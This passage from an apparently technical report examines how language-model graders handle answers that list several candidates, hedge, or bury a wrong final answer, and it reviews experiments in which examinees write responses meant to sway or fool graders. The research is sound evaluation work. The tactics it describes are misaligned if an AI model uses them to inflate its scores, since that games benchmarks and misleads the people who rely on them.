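which is positive only when $q > t$. With $t = 0.5$, a mistake costs one point. In the first example above, the list now has to beat "I don't know" as well as the single guess, which requires $0.65m + 0.007 > 0.5$, so the break-even $m$ rises from 0.60 to about 0.76. On the hard questions no value of $m$ is high enough. Even if the grader accepted every mixed answer, it would accept the examinee's lists only 46% of the time, and the examinee should admit that it doesn't know.

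Deducting points for mistakes discourages listing several answers only if a rejected list counts as a mistake. Under SimpleQA Verified's milder rule, a list would score 0 if the grader followed the rule and 1 if it wrongly accepted the list, so listing could never score worse than "I don't know". SimpleQA's harsher rule therefore seems safer for a benchmark that deducts points.

### When errors change a ranking

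Grader errors need not change the order of the examinees. The score formula can be written as

$$s = \text{FPR} + J a, \qquad J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarizes how good a grader is with $J$, known as Youden's index. If the grader has the same two error rates for every examinee and $J$ is positive, a higher true accuracy always means a higher expected score, and the errors only shrink the gaps between examinees. With error rates of 5% and 3%, $J$ is $1 - 0.05 - 0.03 = 0.92$, and the 6.5 points between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would correspond to a true gap of about 7.1 points.

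The grader's error rates are no longer the same for both examinees when one lists several answers more often. Suppose Examinee A always gives one answer and is right on 45% of the questions. With the earlier values for $g$ and $f$, its observed score is 44.8%. Examinee B is the model from the last table, whose best guess is right 40% of the time and which lists several answers on the hard half of the questions. If the grader accepts 70% of mixed answers, B scores 48.2% and ranks above A, even though A's best guesses are right more often.

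If lists get no credit, B's true accuracy is even lower. B earns points only on the easier half, so $a = 0.5 \times 0.65$, or 32.5%. With the same prompt, the grader has a false positive rate of 2% on A's responses and about 25% on B's, because so many of B's wrong responses contain the reference answer. If the grader accepted only half of the mixed answers, B would score 43.7% and A would stay just ahead.

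Statisticians have a standard correction for grader errors, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the score formula for the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{s - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for model graders, estimating the grader's error rates from responses that people have also marked. With their example grader and a raw score of 30%, about 200 such responses, split evenly between right and wrong, give a 95% confidence interval roughly ten percentage points wide. They show that the correction still works if the proportion of right answers differs between the marked sample and the benchmark, as long as the grader's two error rates are the same in both.

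Lists break that last condition. If testers estimated the error rates on A's responses alone and applied them to both examinees, they would get A's 45% exactly right and put B at 48.6%, slightly further from the truth than its raw score. Fiedler found the same kind of failure without any deliberate listing. In a simulation with a true gap of five points, where $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, shared error rates estimated the gap less accurately than the raw scores did. Fiedler also compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. One grader had a $J$ of 0.09 on Gemma's responses and 0.38 on Qwen's, and a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. These are very poor graders, whereas the one for the statute questions had a $J$ of 0.82. The better the grader, the less a given difference in error rates distorts the corrected comparison.

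Error rates can also differ because the grader and the examinee make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) scored models by whether they agreed with a judge model's own answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family. A stored reference answer should reduce this problem, since the grader no longer has to supply the answer. The paper's advice to estimate error rates separately for each pair of examinee and grader still applies. For mixed answers, this requires people to mark a sample of each examinee's actual responses, including its lists.

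### How many test responses are enough

A benchmark builder can also test the grader directly by giving it mixed answers and counting how many it accepts. Zero acceptances don't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $m$, the chance that the grader rejects all of $n$ independent trials is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

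$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a grader rejects all 30 responses in a test, its true acceptance rate could still be about 10%. If it rejects all 300 in a larger test, the rate is probably below 1%. A single acceptance among the 300 would raise that upper bound to about 1.6%.

Far fewer trials are enough to show whether listing several answers would raise a score. On the hard questions above, the break-even $m$ was 0.34, and if the grader rejects eight mixed answers out of eight, $m$ is below that at 95% confidence. The larger test is useful for limiting how much listing could add to a score. If $m$ is below 1% and the examinee's lists contain the right answer 65% of the time, accepted mixed answers can add at most about 0.65 points, even if the examinee lists several answers on every question.

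The trials must be independent, though. Sending the same response to the grader 300 times mostly measures how consistent the grader is on one question, and three rewordings of each of 100 lists provide less information than 300 lists from different questions. The bound also applies only to the kind of response tested. A grader that rejects 300 lists like "Madrid, Barcelona or Seville" might still accept a response that names Madrid and later withdraws it, or one that hides a second candidate in a long explanation. Each of these kinds of response needs its own 300 trials for the same 1% bound.

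## Controlled experiments with mixed, hedged and contradictory answers

Whether listing several answers improves a response's grade depends on how often graders accept mixed answers, which only an experiment can measure. The obvious design is to change only how a response presents its answers and see whether the grade changes. Khatore and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this and found that the manipulations they tried mostly failed to raise scores. They concluded that graders are generally robust to low-effort manipulation of the text, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

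### Four ways to answer the same question

Khatore and colleagues took questions from two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and removed the options. They filtered out questions with key phrases such as "which of the following". GPT-4.1 mini then sorted the rest into qualitative and quantitative questions, which gave 106 and 92 from GPQA-Diamond and 1,405 and 1,962 from MMLU-Pro. (The GPQA numbers add up to 198, the size of the whole test, so the filter apparently removed nothing there.)

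Two examinees, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, answered every question in four conditions:

- In the baseline condition, the examinee gave a concise answer of three or four sentences.
- In the verbose condition, it wrote 10 to 15 sentences.
- In the "strategic" condition, it tried to win over the grader. It could include several answers if it was unsure, and it had instructions to stay vague.
- In the "forward" condition, it saw the answer options. It put the option it thought most correct near the start and the one it thought least correct near the end, and presented both as equally valid.

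This produced about 28,500 responses. GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B graded them using both binary and continuous scores. All four are much weaker than the models that testers such as Artificial Analysis now use as graders.

The attack success rate is the share of questions on which the manipulated response scored higher than the same examinee's baseline response. Under binary scoring, this means a 0 became a 1, while under continuous scoring any rise counts, such as one from 0.2 to 0.3. Khatore and colleagues also report Cohen's $d$, the mean score of the manipulated responses minus the baseline mean, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A negative $d$ means the manipulation lowered scores on average.

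The table gives $d$ for the strategic condition on GPQA-Diamond, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Scoring and grader | GPT-4.1 mini, qualitative | GPT-4.1 mini, quantitative | Qwen2.5-7B, qualitative | Qwen2.5-7B, quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, Qwen3-4B | 0.09 (9.4%) | −0.54 (4.3%) | −0.24 (2.8%) | 0.03 (7.6%) |
| Binary, GPT-4.1 mini | −0.13 (3.8%) | −0.58 (1.1%) | −0.11 (2.8%) | −0.21 (1.1%) |
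| Binary, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.12 (3.8%) | −0.66 (6.5%) | −0.08 (3.8%) | −0.10 (4.3%) |
| Binary, Gemma-2-2B | 0.24 (2.8%) | −0.34 (0%) | 0.30 (7.5%) | 0.13 (7.6%) |
| Continuous, Qwen3-4B | −0.24 (18.9%) | −0.79 (17.4%) | 0.22 (47.5%) | 0.11 (36.0%) |
| Continuous, GPT-4.1 mini | −0.04 (34.9%) | −0.48 (32.6%) | 0.06 (41.5%) | 0.06 (48.9%) |
| Continuous, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.07 (20.7%) | −0.48 (21.7%) | 0.14 (34.9%) | 0.07 (34.8%) |
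| Continuous, Gemma-2-2B | −0.14 (15.1%) | −0.60 (13.0%) | 0.07 (23.6%) | −0.13 (28.3%) |

Attack success ranged from 0% to 9.4% under binary scoring and from 13% to 49% under continuous scoring. The effect size was negative in 20 of the 32 cells. Khatore and colleagues report similar results for the verbose and forward conditions and for MMLU-Pro. They rejected their hypothesis that the manipulations would raise scores.

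### Most of the GPQA differences could be chance

The table in Khatore and colleagues' paper does not match either of their statements that all comparisons reached $p < 0.05$ and that the baseline always scored higher, except with Gemma as the grader on GPQA-Diamond. Eight cells with other graders have a positive $d$, six of them under continuous scoring.

The $p$-values can also be checked from $d$ alone. For two groups of $n$ responses each, the test statistic is approximately

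$$z \approx d\,\sqrt{n/2},$$

and $p < 0.05$ requires a $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 106 questions, $d$ has to be at least 0.27 in either direction, and with 92 questions at least 0.29. Only nine of the 32 cells reach that. Eight of them are GPT-4.1 mini's answers to quantitative questions, where the strategic condition lowered the score with every grader and both kinds of scoring. The ninth is Gemma's binary grading of Qwen's answers to qualitative questions, and there the attack raised the score. (One or two of 32 comparisons should reach $p < 0.05$ by luck.) On the MMLU-Pro sets an effect of about 0.07 is enough, so the claim may well be true there.

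The pattern across the eight cells suggests an explanation that has little to do with the graders. A quantitative question needs a number, and an examinee trying to stay vague may leave it out. Any competent grader would then reject the response, as it would a blank one.

### A grader that accepts almost everything looks robust

Gemma-2-2B gave much higher binary scores on GPQA-Diamond than the other graders did, and on some subsets it accepted every response. Khatore and colleagues call this an anomaly and take it as a sign that not every small model is suited to grading.

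The published numbers suggest that Gemma accepted nearly every baseline response. For GPT-4.1 mini's qualitative answers, an attack success rate of 2.8% means that three of 106 responses went from rejected to accepted. With so few changes, $d$ can only be as large as 0.24 if the scores hardly vary. Both figures fit if Gemma accepted 103 of the baseline responses and all 106 of the strategic ones. On the quantitative questions, an attack success rate of zero and a $d$ of −0.34 fit if it accepted all 92 baseline responses and 87 of the strategic ones.

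So the only attack success rate of exactly 0% in the table probably comes from a grader that had accepted every baseline answer, which left no rejections to overturn. Attack success rates are hard to interpret without the grader's ordinary false positive rate. The other graders' results have a milder form of the same problem, since the rate is a share of all questions, including those the examinee already got right. If the baseline is right half the time, an attack success rate of 4% means 8% of the failures became successes.

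### An attack can fail even if the grader is fooled

The average score of strategic responses depends on how many of them contain the right answer and how often the grader accepts those that do. The experiment measured only the combined effect. Suppose an examinee scores 45% with ordinary answers, and only 25% of its strategic responses mention the right answer. Even if the grader were fooled into accepting every one of those, the score would still drop 20 points, to 25%.

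The strategic condition didn't guarantee that a response contained the right answer, because the examinee was allowed to be inaccurate and decided for itself when it was unsure. The one strategic response that Khatore and colleagues print is a single vague answer, not a list of several. The question was how the spectrum of doubly ionized lithium compares with hydrogen's. The baseline response was that the wavelengths are one-ninth as long. The strategic response was that they are typically shorter, by a factor related to the square of the atomic number, without giving a figure. SimpleQA's rules would probably class the strategic response as "not attempted".

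The forward condition is closer to a real test of mixed answers, since each response was supposed to contain two incompatible options. But the examinee had to work out which option was correct. When it chose wrongly, the response could contain two wrong answers, and the grader was right to reject it. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the examinee saw the options in the forward condition but not in the baseline. If it finds the right answer 45% of the time without options and 60% of the time with them, the forward responses score below the baseline whenever the grader accepts fewer than about 75% of the mixed answers. A grader that accepted 70% would count as robust in this experiment, even though listing answers would still raise scores on many hard questions, where the break-even acceptance rate is lower.

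Nobody labelled the manipulated responses by hand, so the share that contained the right answer is unknown for both conditions. A few hundred labels would have been enough to estimate both that share and the acceptance rate of mixed answers.

The verbose condition has a similar flaw. Khatore and colleagues describe it as adding length without changing the content, but the examinee wrote a new, longer response each time, so it may have reached a different answer or added a mistake. The lower scores suggest that these graders don't strongly prefer long responses, but they don't show how a grader would score the same answer with more words around it.

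### Does partial credit make graders easier to fool?

Khatore and colleagues conclude that binary scoring is more robust than continuous scoring, mainly because attack success rates were much higher under continuous scoring. Much of that difference arises because an attack counts as a success whenever the manipulated response scores higher than the baseline, and two differently worded responses will often get slightly different scores on an eleven-step scale. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, 48.9% of Qwen's strategic answers to quantitative questions scored higher than the baseline, but the effect on the mean score was only 0.06 because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

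Effect sizes are a better comparison than attack success rates because a benchmark publishes the mean. Averaged over the 16 cells of each kind, $d$ is −0.14 under both binary and continuous scoring. Excluding Gemma because its binary grades are so poor gives averages of −0.22 for binary scoring and −0.12 for continuous scoring. This again favours binary scoring, but by much less than the attack success rates do.

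With Qwen as the examinee, the mean under continuous scoring rose in seven of eight cells. None of the rises is significant alone, and the cells are far from independent, because four graders read the same two sets of responses. Still, this is what one would expect if partial credit gave something to weak, noncommittal answers that a binary grader would reject. GPT-4.1 mini's mean fell in all eight cells. It is probably the stronger examinee, so giving up a clear answer would lower its score more.

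The experiment adds little to the case for binary scoring, but that case still seems reasonable because partial credit for a mixed answer breaks a rule such as SimpleQA's.

### Doubt about a single answer

Graders could also react to the tone of a response. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested this separately from the number of candidate answers in a response. They used 320 short factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They wrote every answer in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), once as a flat assertion and once with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". This produced 5,120 responses, each with one candidate answer.

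GPT-4o-mini was given the question, the reference answer and one response, and graded 99.8% of the responses correctly. It accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. Only ten grades were wrong, and seven of those came from a question where the benchmark treated "Luna" as a wrong answer for the Moon. So hedging did not lead the grader to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, which roughly matches SimpleQA's rule for a hedged single answer.

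Unlike the main experiment, Datta and Baitalik's small pilot had suggested that the grader penalized hedging. On 80 responses built from five questions, the grader accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers (19 of 20) but only 60% of the correct hedged ones (12 of 20). When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found unnatural or ambiguous wording, especially in the Hindi templates. The gap disappeared after they rewrote the templates. Tests with EMBER, an earlier benchmark, had shown that graders penalize expressions of uncertainty. Datta and Baitalik do not claim to refute that finding, since they used only one grader, one prompt and very short answers.

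Tone mattered a great deal when the grader had to choose between two responses:

| Pair (1,280 each) | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged and correct, against assertive and wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The grader almost never called a tie between two correct answers, although it was allowed to. But confidence outweighed correctness in only two of 1,280 cases. A leaderboard built on pairwise comparisons might therefore reward an examinee for sounding confident, while a benchmark that grades each response separately against a reference probably wouldn't, at least for answers this simple.

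These results don't show how graders handle responses that give two candidate answers, such as "Madrid or Barcelona". A grader can ignore a hedge and compare the answer, which the hedge leaves unchanged, but when a response gives two candidates, the grader has to decide what the answer is.

### When the right answer comes first and the wrong one last

Khatore and colleagues always asked for responses with the correct option near the start and the incorrect one near the end. If graders give more weight to whatever comes last, this order makes them look stricter than they are, and responses in the reverse order might have passed more often.

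The position of the answer has a large effect on language models in a related task. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models 500 worked solutions to school mathematics problems and moved the text that states the answer. Accuracy was 94% with the answer at the end, 53% in the middle and 15% at the start. When a conflicting answer was added at the end, the model followed it in 39% of cases. In a smaller check with 100 solutions, a neutral closing sentence led to no such errors, so the model was responding to the conflicting answer rather than to the presence of an extra sentence. But these models were solving problems without a reference to compare with, so a grader may behave quite differently.

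*Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges* (2026) uses a cleaner design for testing graders. In one of its experiments, each response contains two three-digit numbers, an earlier one and a final one. The researchers keep the response the same and change only which number is the reference, which flips the correct grade. The response's length, style and other features are identical in both cases, so they can't explain a difference in grades. The 24 pairs are balanced by how close the two numbers are and by which one comes first.

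The researchers also vary whether a short cue appears between the two numbers. If a cue makes a grader give more weight to the earlier number, they expect higher grades when that number is the reference and lower grades when it isn't. A grader that judged only the final number would show neither change. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The responses are also artificial, and 24 pairs of numbers fall far short of a benchmark.

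Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, ran a similar experiment with questions about images. Their grader checks a response against a list of criteria. Where a criterion has a definite answer, the grader only copies the relevant value from the response, without seeing the reference, and a program then compares that value with the reference. They built 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds, and measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit. In a second version the grader could see the reference values, and in a third it judged the criteria itself, without the program.

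| Kind of response | Reference hidden | Reference visible | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis without a final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Off-topic | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to deceive the grader | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

The false positive rate is higher in every row when the reference is visible. The differences are only a few points, and with 250 responses of each kind, some of them could be due to chance. But they all go in the direction we would expect if a grader given the right answer tends to find it in the response. The Humanity's Last Exam prompt has this weakness because it gives the reference to the same model that extracts the final answer.

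One of the three patterns in the last row is mostly sound reasoning that ends in the wrong choice, such as a response that calculates several candidate solutions and picks one that doesn't apply. Yu and colleagues don't report a separate rate for this pattern, and they screened out responses that accidentally contained the target answer. The 18% is therefore mainly evidence about persuasive wrong answers and can't be used as the acceptance rate for mixed ones. The first row may be more relevant, since Yu and colleagues note that its responses can mention the correct answer several times in their reasoning without selecting it, but it is unclear how many of those survived the screening.

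### When the grader disagrees with the reference

All these experiments depend on the grader treating the reference as the standard. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders do this. For questions from four existing datasets, it replaced each correct reference with either a random answer of the same type or a plausible wrong one. In one example, the new reference names the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The grader's instructions, taken from SimpleQA, stayed the same, so a response that names Bing Russell should now pass and one that names Shere Khan should fail.

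The table gives acceptance rates under random swaps for two datasets, NQ-Open (general questions) and SciQ (school science). The last two columns are 100% minus the reported accuracy.

| Grader | Matches the swapped reference, NQ-Open | Same, SciQ | True but contradicts the swapped reference, NQ-Open | Same, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 14.0% | 8.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 32.1% | 8.2% | 18.8% |
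| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 30.3% | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9% | 47.1% | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 7.4% | 8.2% |

A perfect grader would have 100% in the first two columns and 0% in the last two. GPT-4o rejected most responses that repeated the reference, because the reference was wrong and contradicted the model's built-in knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B often made the opposite mistake and accepted the true answer even though the reference contradicted it. GPT-5 did far better. Across all four datasets, it accepted at least 98.5% of the responses that matched a randomly swapped reference, so current graders may have mostly stopped rejecting responses that match a wrong reference. Among the Qwen models without built-in reasoning, some of the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones.

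Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the graders' own knowledge causes the failures. When they replaced the reference with the grader's own answer, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared. The drop was also smaller for questions about fast-changing facts, where a grader is less likely to have a firm answer of its own. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes the same mechanism in judges that have no reference. One judge flagged 20% of correct answers as wrong when given only the answer, and 54% when also given the question. The question contained no evidence about the answer, but it seems to have prompted the judge to produce its own answer and mark any other as an error.

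Better instructions helped only partly. Lee and colleagues measured the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy with the original references and with random swaps. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference cut the gap on NQ-Open from 37 to 23 points. Asking it to reason first widened the gap on SciQ from 49 to 66 points, because the model could use its reasoning to explain why the reference was mistaken. With plausible swaps, however, reasoning first narrowed the gap on all four datasets.

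References on real benchmarks are usually right, so the swaps exaggerate how often this happens. The swaps matter for mixed answers because a grader's training also affects how it judges each city in "Madrid or Barcelona". The grader might reject the response more firmly because Barcelona is wrong, or accept it because Madrid is right. Each response in the study contained a single answer, so the data fit either possibility.

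The same tables include a control in which the reference is correct and the response gives one plausible wrong answer. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 1.0% of these responses, Qwen2.5-7B (also a grader in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*) accepted 12.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B accepted more than half. An examinee graded by Llama-3.1-8B could therefore earn undeserved points without listing several answers.

A correct reference can mislead a grader too, if a response imitates it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, rewrote flawed solutions to olympiad problems in the style of the official solution and asked graders to find the error. An attack succeeded if the grader had located the error in the original version but missed it after the rewrite. The attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 8% without an attack to 55% with one, and for DeepSeek-R1 from 8% to 32%. Finding an error in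 a long solution is much harder than comparing two short answers, so these rates shouldn't be applied to benchmarks like SimpleQA. But they suggest a risk for responses with long explanations, where the wording around a wrong final answer can closely resemble the reference.

### Tests that treat several answers as a category of their own

Tests of automated grading have included mixed answers for some time but have seldom reported a separate error rate for them. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) covers medical exam questions. The researchers simulated responses from students who don't know the answer and guess, and 584 of these combined the correct answer with a plausible incorrect one, which the exam's guidelines require to be graded as incorrect. On one question, the simulated responses overlapped so much with real correct ones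 that the researchers expected a high risk of misgrading. But other strategies, such as copying random words from the question, made up more than nine-tenths of the sample, so the overlap doesn't show how the mixed responses fared.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) varies the number of wrong statements directly. Each of its 15 questions has a checklist of ten elements, and each element has a matching distractor, a false or merely related statement on the same point. The researchers include a random subset of the correct elements and replace each omitted element with its distractor 65% of the time. Their worked example contains five correct elements and one distractor. The grader correctly ignores the distractor and gets nine of its ten decisions right. Its one mistake is to credit an expansion valve that the response never mentions, probably because another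 sentence is about expansion. One example is weak evidence, but it shows that a grader can award a point for something that isn't in the response.

For the language model *SanSi* (2026), the developers used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to grade answers to 3,000 questions as correct, partial, hedged or wrong. A hedged answer gives several candidates, one of which is right, and earns no credit. The separate label is sensible because it lets the developers count how often an examinee answers that way. They checked the grader on 9,144 answers that matched the reference exactly and 499 answers that they had moved to a different question, and it graded all of them correctly. Neither group contains mixed answers, so the check doesn't show how reliably the grader uses the "hedged" label.

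*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) has the same gap. Under its grading rule, a wrong selected answer is marked wrong even if the response contains a correct argument elsewhere. The researchers tested their grader on several hundred constructed cases from GPQA, AIME and MATH, including wrong numbers that were off by one and right answers in unusual notation. The grader made three mistakes, all on empty answers. None of the cases puts a right answer next to a wrong one, although the rule was written for that situation and the researchers could have built such cases from the right and wrong answers they already had.

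## Checks of graders against human judgement

Researchers can also have people mark models' ordinary benchmark responses and count how often the grader gives the same verdict. Unlike an experiment with manipulated answers, this shows how far a published score is from the one human markers would have given. But few ordinary responses mix right and wrong answers, so a check of several hundred may include only a few that do.

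### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which the grader and a human marker give the same verdict. It overstates a grader's ability when nearly all responses deserve the same verdict. If an examinee is right 95% of the time, a grader that accepts every response without checking it agrees with the human marker on 95% of them.

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both correct for this. They have the same form,

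$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two differ only in $p_e$. If the person accepts a share $h$ of the responses and the grader a share $g$, then

$$p_e^{\kappa} = hg + (1-h)(1-g), \qquad p_e^{\pi} = \left(\frac{h+g}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{h+g}{2}\right)^2.$$

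Kappa calculates chance agreement from each marker's own acceptance rate, so it gives a systematically lenient grader a slightly high score. Suppose a person accepts 60 of 100 responses, and the grader accepts the same 60 and 20 more. They agree on 80% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.55 and a pi of 0.52. Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an earlier version of their paper and switched to pi for this reason.

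Neither measure reveals a serious error on a rare kind of response. In this invented example, a grader marks 1,000 responses and gets everything right except the mixed answers, all of which it accepts:

| Kind of response | Number | Person | Grader | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 700 | accept | accept | 700 |
| One wrong answer | 290 | reject | reject | 290 |
| Mixed answer | 10 | reject | accept | 0 |

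The grader would give a point to any list that included the right answer, yet its results against human judgement look excellent. Percent agreement is 99%, kappa and pi are both 0.98, and the false positive rate is 10/300, or 3.3%.

### Thirteen graders on trivia questions

Thakur and colleagues chose an easy task, reasoning that if a grader struggles there, caution is needed on harder ones. They took 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with short answers. Nine models answered them: six versions of Meta's Llama-2, two of Mistral 7B, and GPT-4 Turbo. The thirteen graders were eleven language models plus the exact-match and "contains" checks. Three people first marked 1,200 responses. On average they agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time (a pi of 0.96), so a single person marked the rest.

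The models are from 2023 and 2024, and the results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 Turbo, with a pi of 0.87, and Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, both with 0.88, came fairly close to the human markers. The next best grader, Llama-3.1 8B, had a pi of 0.77. The table shows the percentage scores that people and four of the graders gave each examinee.

| Examinee | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3 70B | Mistral 7B | "Contains" |
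|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 92.75 | 96.25 | 70.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, base | 83.75 | 82.5 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 13B, base | 72.75 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 80.75 | 60.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, chat | 72.25 | 73.0 | 75.75 | 82.5 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 71.75 | 69.75 | 73.5 | 80.25 | 57.25 |
| Llama-2 7B, base | 62.5 | 60.5 | 64.25 | 72.5 | 50.75 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 60.75 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 44.0 |
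| Llama-2 13B, chat | 56.5 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 74.75 | 46.25 |
| Llama-2 7B, chat | 56.0 | 54.5 | 57.0 | 69.0 | 39.0 |

Thakur and colleagues report that even the best graders' scores differed from the human scores by up to 5 points. Their full results include larger gaps for one examinee, the chat version of Llama-2 13B, which scored 56.5% with human graders, 64% with Llama-3 70B and 64.75% with Llama-3.1 70B. Only one of its 400 responses passed exact match, so it almost always wrote something other than the bare reference answer. Perhaps the extra text made its mistakes harder for the graders to spot.

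Two graders with nearly the same pi can also make different kinds of mistakes. Thakur and colleagues describe each grader with a simple model. It gives the verdict the guidelines require with probability $P_c$, and otherwise it ignores the response and says "correct" with probability $P_+$. The two error rates follow directly:

$$\text{FPR} = (1-P_c)\,P_+, \qquad \text{FNR} = (1-P_c)(1-P_+).$$

The false positive and false negative rates add up to $1-P_c$, so $P_c$ equals Youden's index. For GPT-4 Turbo, $P_c$ was 0.87 and $P_+$ was 0.69, which gives a false positive rate of about 9% and a false negative rate of about 4%. For Llama-3 70B, $P_+$ was 0.90, and the rates work out to about 12% and 1%. Llama-2 70B almost never rejected a right answer but accepted about a third of the wrong ones. It also accepted many replies with no content, despite fairly high agreement with people.

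### The error rate for too many names

The guidelines for the human markers allow extra information unless it is wrong or conflicts with the rest of the response, so a mixed answer should fail. To find out which errors the graders missed, Thakur and colleagues hand-labelled the errors in 900 responses from the base version of Llama-2 7B. The last two columns show how often each grader rejected responses with a given error.

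| Error | Share of responses | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name or thing | 86.9% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Under-specified | 37.3% | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Too few names | 2.47% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Too many names | 2.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Other | 1.23% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The row for too many names is the closest thing in the study to an error rate for mixed answers. Its example is the response that lists the five Tudor monarchs and adds James I. The graders rejected about 90% of the responses in this row, but there were very few of them, and the paper doesn't give the number. If the 2.7% refers to all 900 responses, there were about 24. There may have been only 11, with each grader accepting one, if the percentages are out of 405 responses. The shares in the two rarest rows, 2.47% and 1.23%, are exactly what 10 and 5 responses out of 405 would give, and the rejection rates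 in those rows fit those counts too.

If a grader accepts one response in 11, the 95% confidence interval for its true acceptance rate is 0.2% to 41%. With two acceptances in 24, the interval would be 1% to 27%. In the earlier example with hard questions, listing three answers helped once the grader accepted more than about 34% of mixed answers. Eleven responses are too few to rule out a rate that high, even for the study's two best graders.

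The evidence on under-specified answers, such as "Edward" for Edward VI, is much better. GPT-4 Turbo accepted about two-thirds of them and Llama-3 70B about three-quarters, although they should be rejected under the guidelines. So an examinee might have gained more with these graders by leaving out details than by adding names. The vague responses in the experiment by Khatore and colleagues did worse, but an under-specified response at least contains part of the reference answer.

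### Why a crude check ranked the examinees well

"Contains" matching understated every examinee's accuracy, by 15 points on average, but ranked the examinees almost exactly as people did. In the table of scores, it reversed only one pair of neighbours, the instruct version of Mistral 7B and the chat version of Llama-2 13B. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B also reversed that pair, along with another pair whose human scores differed by half a point, or two answers. Thakur and colleagues report a rank correlation with the human order of 0.99 for "contains", 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.93 for Llama-3 70B.

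The paper compares such a grader to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down by a similar amount. The grader can still rank examinees correctly if their scores are far apart and they lose similar amounts. The human scores here range from 56% to 91.5%. The grader is less reliable for measuring the gaps between examinees. Human graders put GPT-4 Turbo 7.75 points ahead of the base version of Llama-2 70B, while "contains" put it only 2 points ahead.

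The good ranking also depended on the examinees giving short answers. Their prompts included short sample answers, and the chat versions were instructed to reply in a few words. An examinee that listed twenty names per question could have come first under "contains", so a high rank correlation among examinees that answer briefly is not evidence that a check works on responses that list many names.

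### Newer graders match people about as well as people match each other

Chandak and colleagues repeated this kind of check with newer models and harder questions. Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B) answered 200 questions each from MMLU-Pro and all 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond, without seeing the answer options. Two of the researchers independently rated each response against the reference answer on a scale from 1 to 5, using web searches and calculators. Dropping the questions that didn't work without options left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

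On both sets, larger graders such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout agreed with a human marker about as often as the two human markers agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, came close. On the MATH problems, where a program supplied the correct verdicts, the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached a pi of 0.97. Multiple choice reached only 0.26 on the same problems, mostly because examinees picked the right option for questions they couldn't answer without options.

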